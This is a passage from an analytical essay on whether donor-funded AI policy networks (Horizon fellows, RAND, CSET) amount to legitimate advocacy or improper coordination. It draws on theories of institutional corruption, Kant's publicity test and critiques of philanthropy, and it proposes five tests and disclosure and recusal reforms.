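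OpenAI could lawfully send its subpoenas, but the principle in *NAACP v. Alabama* gave Encode and the Midas Project a serious reason to withhold their donors' names. A critic who calls that refusal suspicious should say the same of Build American AI, which has the same right to keep its donors private.

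## Where coalition work becomes improper coordination

Defenders of the network can accept most of the critics' facts and still deny that anyone did wrong. They can argue that citizens may pool their money and plan together, that these groups used methods common in Washington and published their funding, and that this was therefore ordinary advocacy. No single defender has made exactly this argument, but its parts appear in the replies that Mike Levine, Remco Zwetsloot and others gave to reporters. Each premise is at least partly true, but the argument also relies on the unstated assumption that ordinary advocacy is acceptable.

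### Allies normally coordinate

Political scientists expect people who want the same policy to work together. In the 1980s Paul Sabatier and Hank Jenkins-Smith developed the advocacy coalition framework, a way of studying how policy changes over a decade or more. Maricopa Community Colleges' *Advocacy Coalitions* quotes their definition of a coalition, which covers officials, interest group leaders and researchers who share a set of beliefs and show "a nontrivial degree of coordinated activity." A Senate aide, a RAND scientist and a foundation officer could belong to one coalition without doing anything improper.

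*The advocacy coalition framework* (Weible and Nohrstedt, 2012) distinguishes weak coordination, such as exchanging information, from strong coordination, in which allies make and carry out joint plans. Allies tend to rely on looser cooperation where the law makes formal alliances difficult. American charities, for example, must share a lobbying limit if they bind themselves to one another's decisions on legislation, which gives them a reason to stay separate. Loose cooperation is therefore not a sign that allies are hiding a closer arrangement.

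The framework is still widely used, and *The Advocacy Coalition Framework* (Jenkins-Smith and Weible, 2025) collects eleven recent case studies. *Coalitions, coordination, and contestation* (Wesche, Dütschke and colleagues, 2025) closely examines 45 documents selected from more than 700 articles and concludes that shared beliefs, trust and access to resources all help allies coordinate. Some funders study the subject for practical reasons, and the Public Welfare Foundation (2025) has published a review of research on what helps advocacy coalitions form.

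The network's critics also coordinate. *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reports that several civil society groups, including the American Civil Liberties Union and Public Citizen, held a joint Capitol Hill briefing on AI and civil rights in September 2023. The groups must have agreed on a date, a subject and speakers, and there was nothing improper about doing so.

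The framework describes what coalitions do but has no standard for judging their conduct, so a coalition that invented fake citizens would still fit the definition. It does include a useful warning about the "devil shift," people's tendency to exaggerate both the power and the malice of their opponents. David Sacks's phrase "Doomer Industrial Complex" and Brendan Steinhauser's claim that "all of the money" opposed regulation may be examples.

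The word "pool" also obscures how many people contributed. If 100,000 people each give $50 to a cause, the total is some indication of how many people support it. The same $5 million from one couple shows only that they care about the cause and are rich. Weible and Nohrstedt list money and supporters who can be mobilized as separate resources. In 2023 the network had plenty of money but not many supporters it could mobilize.

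### When common practice is the problem

Levine and Zwetsloot both answered questions about Horizon by pointing to other programs that pay for congressional fellows, including TechCongress and the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS). The comparison is a good reply to anyone who thinks Horizon invented the practice, but it does not show that private donors should pay congressional staff at all.

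Theories of institutional corruption explain how a lawful, common and well-meant practice could still do harm. In *Institutional Corruption Defined* (2013), the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig applies the term to systematic and strategic influence, even if legal, that diverts an institution from its purpose or weakens public trust in it. He compares this influence to a magnet that pulls a compass needle away from north.

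In *Theories of Institutional Corruption*, the political theorist Dennis Thompson (2018) compares bribery and institutional corruption by what the official gains, what the benefactor gets, and how the two are connected. In bribery, an official receives a personal gain and takes some action in return, and a corrupt motive connects the two. In institutional corruption, the official gains something useful for the job, the benefactor gets access rather than a particular decision, and the arrangement tends to undermine the institution's proper procedures, even if nobody has a corrupt motive.

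A Horizon fellow fits the first two parts quite well. The senator gains a specialist who is useful only for the office's work, and someone the donor's program selected gains regular access to the office. The third part is harder to judge. One of Thompson's principles of legislative ethics is that lawmakers should decide on the merits. Free help with one subject might pull an office away from the priorities it would otherwise have chosen, but it might also correct priorities based on ignorance. Lessig's compass analogy depends on a known north, and people disagree about how much attention Congress should give to AI catastrophe.

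Theorists also disagree about blame. Seumas Miller calls something "corruption" only if someone intended or foresaw the harm, or could have avoided contributing to it. Mark Warren requires hypocrisy, in which officials claim to include everyone affected by a decision but secretly exclude some of them. Thompson objects that Warren's condition would miss the many harmful practices that happen openly. If Thompson is right, publishing the grants is not a complete defense.

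Lessig concedes that calling an influence corrupting does not settle whether anyone should stop it, because its benefits may exceed its harm. The Washington Post weakened the Nixon administration and public trust in it, and few people regret that. So a critic who proved that donors had changed what Congress worked on would still have to show that the change was for the worse.

### What a public grant page achieves

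Open Philanthropy can fairly say that it did not hide its grants to RAND or Horizon, but listing them in a database makes them public only in a weak sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) sets out several meanings of "public" distinguished by the legal philosopher David Luban. A fact may be public because everyone knows it or could find it out. In a stronger sense, it is public because people also know that others know it, or because they are actively debating it. A grant database only gives people the chance to find out. A Senate aide who has to read a licensing proposal by the afternoon will probably not search a donor's database for the author's employer. David Skaggs wanted "full disclosure of where these folks are coming from," which requires that the information reach the office.

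Immanuel Kant proposed a test for the plan itself. In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), he wrote that actions affecting other people's rights are wrong if their "maxim," the principle behind them, is "incompatible with publicity." In one of his examples, a large state that intends to absorb a small neighbor cannot announce its principle, because other small states would unite against it. Passing the test does not prove that an action is right, since a powerful enough tyrant could announce his plans and carry them out anyway.

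The result depends on how generally someone states the principle. The police cannot announce that they will raid a warehouse on Tuesday, but they can announce that they sometimes raid without warning. What Jeff Alstott did in his April 2023 email can also plausibly be described in two ways. "Ask for comments on a draft before publishing it" would pass easily, while "Let congressional staff read a plan before its opponents can answer it" would do much worse.

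As a refinement, Luban suggested that if publicity would ruin a plan, this counts against the plan only when the people who would ruin it have good moral grounds for doing so. Criminals who would flee a raid if it were announced have no such grounds. Researchers who would have argued against licensing had a good reason to speak up, so avoiding their objections would be a poor reason for secrecy. Preventing an unfinished draft from being misquoted would be a better reason.

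Unlike Kant, the 19th-century utilitarian Henry Sidgwick thought it could be right to do in secret what would be wrong to do openly, and that this opinion should itself stay fairly secret. Effective altruism draws a good deal on utilitarian thought, so critics have some reason to ask whether its members reason this way. But the published parts of the RAND leaks contain no such argument, and Jason Matheny gave his advice about taking influential government jobs in a talk under his own name.

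Thompson and the political theorist Amy Gutmann proposed a more practical standard in *Democracy and Disagreement* (1996). Some secrets are acceptable, but the public should be able to debate the rules that allow them. By this standard, a think tank does not have to publish every draft, but it should publish its policy on when it advises officials privately.

### The scale of one donor

Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford, argued in the Stanford Social Innovation Review that large philanthropy is a form of power with very little accountability. Voters cannot remove a foundation's leaders, and a foundation has no customers to lose. Its grantees know its work best, but they have little incentive to criticize it because they may need another grant.

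Taxpayers also subsidize the causes donors choose, including causes that many taxpayers oppose. In Reich's example, a donor in the top tax bracket in 2017 who gave $1,000 to charity paid only $610, because the deduction saved him $390 in tax.

*Money, Power, and Constraint*, a foundation insider's reply in Boston Review, argued that Reich's idea of accountability was too formal, since foundations worry about their reputations, the tax authorities and angry legislators. It also argued that the underlying problem is wealth, because rich individuals can spend their own money on policy with less disclosure and fewer limits on lobbying. The AI dispute bears this out. Anyone can look up Open Philanthropy's grants to RAND, but the public does not know who gave most of the money behind Public First's or Build American AI's campaigns. Rules that made foundations less attractive could push donors toward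 less visible methods.

Boston Review's *Watchdogging Foundations* argued that journalists could hold foundations to account, but newspapers had cut their coverage of philanthropy as the sector grew. Politico's articles supplied some of the missing scrutiny, even where they claimed too much.

In *Critical Dialogue* (2023), the political theorists Emma Saunders-Hastings and Theodore Lechterman review each other's books on philanthropy and democracy. Lechterman thinks citizens should decide matters of basic justice together, through public institutions. He still sees a legitimate role for donations that fund public debate, but he worries that rich people can fund far more of it. He proposes giving every citizen an equal set of vouchers for groups that take part in public debate, which could then accept only vouchers. Rich donors could buy more, at a price that rises steeply with each purchase.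 Under that system, Dustin Moskovitz could still support a think tank, but supplying most of its budget would cost him far more.

Saunders-Hastings objects to donors taking control of matters that concern everyone, even when they mean well. She does not think good discussion among donors solves the problem. She writes that circles of middle-class donors who decide together where to give "are not democratic bodies but highly deliberative aristocratic ones." Effective altruists argue at length about which causes matter most, which may well improve their choices but gives outsiders no say in them.

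Defenders can fairly reply that Open Philanthropy's policy grants pay for research, advice and staff, while elected officials still make the decisions. That is less intrusive than, for instance, a donor privately deciding how a city's schools will run. The complaint about unequal voices remains, as does Robin Hanson's point in *DC vs. Silicon Valley* about how lopsided the money for AI fellows was. Even if every grant were unobjectionable, officials could still hear mostly from people whom one donor chose.

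### Five tests

These theories suggest five questions that an official, a reporter or a member of the network could ask about a particular act.

1. Does the decision-maker know who is paying? Officials often cannot check technical advice for themselves, so they need to know who supports the person giving it.
2. Does anyone serve two masters? Thompson points out that conflict-of-interest rules concern people's circumstances and not their motives, since a practice can undermine an institution even when nobody has a corrupt motive.
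3. Are apparently independent voices independent? An official who hears the same advice from several organizations will reasonably give it more weight, unless they all depend on the same source.
4. Could the plan survive publication? This is Kant's test with Luban's refinement. It asks whether the plan depends on keeping people with legitimate objections from learning about it.
5. Would the same conduct be accepted from opponents? This guards against the devil shift, which leads people to see strategy in their own side's behavior and conspiracy in the other's.

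A standard formula shows why independence matters so much. If *n* advisers are equally reliable and the correlation between their errors is *r*, their average opinion is only as reliable as that of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent advisers. With ten advisers and a correlation of 0.5, this is 10 / 5.5, or about 1.8. The correlation is an invented figure, but a donor who selects people for similar beliefs will tend to raise it. A senator could hear from a Horizon fellow, a RAND witness and a CSET witness and learn little more than from one of them. The three might be perfectly sincere, and none might know what the others had said.

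The table applies the tests to six kinds of conduct.

| Conduct | Payer known? | Two masters? | Voices independent? | Survives publication? | Acceptable from opponents? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon fellow | Horizon, yes; its donors, perhaps not | Yes, on the donor's main causes | Less so if the office also consults the donor's other grantees | Yes | Only if other donors may do the same |
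| Company-funded fellow | The sponsor, yes; the companies, perhaps not | Yes, on rules for those companies | Less so if the office also hears from their lobbyists | Yes | Only if safety donors may do the same |
| Alstott email | RAND, probably; its donors, unclear | Unclear | In doubt if others repeat the plan without naming him | The plan, yes; the request for privacy, doubtful | Probably not |
| Think tank drafting an order on request | By officials, probably; by the public, no | Depends on its funders' interests | No, if it later praises the order as an outsider | Yes | Yes, if officials also consult others |
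| Private strategy call before a joint letter | Yes, if the letter names its organizers | Usually not | Yes, if the signers present it as a joint effort | Yes | Yes |
| Undisclosed influencer payment | No | Yes | No | No | No |

The strategy call involves the most coordination of the six, since its participants make a joint plan, but it does best on the tests. The influencer payment does worst, though it may involve only one sponsor and one creator. Whether people are doing something wrong therefore depends much more on whether they mislead someone who is relying on them than on how closely they coordinate.

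Readers of a joint letter can see that the signers worked together. *Pacing the Frontier* named two organizers, so notes from a planning call for it would reveal little new. Such a call would be objectionable if the participants had agreed to issue separate statements and pretend that each had reached its view alone.

The two kinds of fellow are more alike than either side usually admits. A company that sells AI has a more direct financial stake than a foundation whose main donor once held shares in Anthropic. But five companies together provided about 35 percent of the money for the AAAS fellows, while Open Philanthropy alone paid for Horizon's entire first cohort. A donor's influence can also do harm without a commercial motive. Lessig notes that ideology can corrupt a court without any money changing hands. Tim Stretton passed the fifth test because he objected to both programs for the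 same reason.

Alstott's email is harder to judge because so much about it is unknown. Sharing a proposal with 40 congressional staffers of both parties is normal. Asking them to keep his name off the internet is more questionable, because anyone who later repeated his ideas would seem to have reached them independently. If a Meta lawyer had privately sent 40 staffers a plan to block AI regulation and made the same request, safety advocates would probably have complained, and with good reason.

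Drafting text for the White House raises few problems at the time, because officials know whom they asked, but it can cause problems later. RAND may already have been helping with the executive order when Alstott testified to a Senate subcommittee in September 2023. If so, senators should have known that Alstott was a contributor to the administration's plans as well as an outside expert. This objection does not apply if the work began after the testimony.

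The influencer payment fits Kant's test almost perfectly. The agency working for Build American AI wanted creators whose audiences might have distrusted the group's backers, so naming the backers would have defeated the purpose. Distrust would also have been a legitimate reaction to learning who had paid for the message. Sabine Hossenfelder's account of the offer she refused describes the same fault on the side warning about AI.

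### Good reasons for confidentiality

Philosophers once had a similar argument about whom secrecy in voting protects, and from whom. John Stuart Mill thought voters hold a public trust and should therefore vote openly, where their neighbors can judge them. But he accepted secrecy as the lesser evil wherever powerful people could punish voters for their choices. Jeremy Bentham gave more weight to that danger and generally favored the secret ballot.

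Several of the cases in this controversy differ on that question. The former OpenAI employees who spoke confidentially to the Midas Project had reason to fear a powerful company, and some of Politico's sources had reason to fear a powerful donor. NAACP members in 1950s Alabama had even more to fear. A billionaire who secretly pays for advertisements has a weaker case for privacy, because the secrecy mainly shields a powerful person from criticism. That case may still have some merit, since wealthy people receive threats too.

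Confidentiality can also protect the public. A report on biological weapons may contain details that would help someone make one, and its authors should not publish those details just to satisfy a test. They could instead publish their rule for withholding such material and let a few officials with security clearances check how they apply it.

Openness can reduce what the public learns. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions that civil servants who expect citizens to request their documents may stop writing things down and talk instead. If every email to a Senate office became public, think tanks would make more phone calls, and a future investigator would have fewer records. According to a review from the Independent Institute, Brian Kogelmann's book *Secret Government* argues more broadly that transparency in legislatures has costs.

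Delayed disclosure can reconcile some of these aims. After the president signs an order, the White House could list the outside groups that supplied text for it. Officials would still get frank advice during the drafting, and critics would learn its source while the order was still new.

The tests can also conflict. Telling officials who pays an adviser helps them weigh claims they cannot check, but it may also lead them to dismiss a sound argument because they dislike the donor. Excluding advisers with divided loyalties can also exclude expertise, because many people who understand advanced AI have worked for AI companies or groups that Open Philanthropy funds. Treating opponents alike can still allow different restrictions. A stricter rule could be fair for a company whose product is the subject of a bill, because the company has a conflict of interest that a charity without a financial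 stake does not. A critic who claims such a difference should be able to explain it without mentioning which side he prefers.

### The price of disclosure and recusal

The easiest reform would be to change the Senate's form for reporting privately paid fellows. The form already lists the sponsoring organization, and it could also require the name of anyone who supplies more than, say, a tenth of that organization's money. Based on recorded grants for 2022 to 2024, Horizon would have had to name Good Ventures, which gave 39 percent of the total. The rule would also need to cover donors who give through intermediaries, because the Silicon Valley Community Foundation passed on about 22 percent. Small donors would keep their privacy, and a sponsor would need only a few minutes to comply.

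Think tanks could do something similar without waiting for the Senate. RAND, for instance, could list its largest relevant funders at the top of every proposal it sends to an official and say whether it has already advised the government on the subject. If only one group did this, its opponents could use the disclosures against it while keeping their own donors hidden. That is a reason to prefer a rule for everyone, but groups that ask AI companies to be more transparent can't easily justify waiting for one.

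Recusal, or withdrawing from work that involves a conflict, would be a greater burden on congressional offices. Stretton's rule would keep fellows away from their funders' issues, so an AI specialist from Horizon would have to avoid much of AI policy, and an office would have little reason to take the fellow. A narrower rule would bar fellows only from work that would substantially affect a company in which they or a major funder had a recent financial interest. Under the narrower rule, the fellow who came to Senator Richard Blumenthal's office directly from OpenAI could have worked on fraud or privacy but not on the licensing plan, so the office would still have lost help on the subject the fellow probably knew best.

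Thompson argues that reformers must find another source for whatever an institution was getting from a corrupting arrangement. Congress was getting expertise, and it could pay for that itself. Zwetsloot told Politico that ideally government offices would have permanent experts of their own, partly so that corporate lobbyists could not overpower them, and that he hoped programs like Horizon would one day be unnecessary. At Horizon's 2027 rates, an ordinary fellow costs $130,000 in salary and $17,000 toward benefits. Paying for 15 of them, the number that the Washington Examiner counted in congressional offices, would cost

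15 × $147,000 = $2,205,000 a year.

That figure excludes recruitment and training, but it is less than Microsoft spent on lobbying in an average quarter of 2023 and 2024. Spending that little would let Congress remove the conflict of interest and keep the experts.

Donors could also limit their own share of a grantee's funding. Open Philanthropy wrote in 2017 that it often hesitated to provide too large a share. A firm limit of one half would have required CSET, whose first grant averaged $11 million a year, to raise $5.5 million a year from other donors or start smaller. If few other donors were interested in the subject in 2019, the limit would have made CSET more independent but considerably reduced its research.

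Saunders-Hastings is most concerned about large gifts with conditions attached, because they settle questions that the public might have wanted to discuss first. Gifts that RAND's president could spend at his discretion avoid much of that problem, although the donor still chose to give the money to a president it trusted. Lechterman suggests that powerful donors give the people affected by their decisions some real input and oversight until democratic institutions can regulate those donors properly. Coefficient Giving could ask a panel that includes researchers like Deborah Raji to review its AI policy grants each year and publish their objections. It would be better if someone else paid the reviewers, so that they could criticize the donor without losing money.
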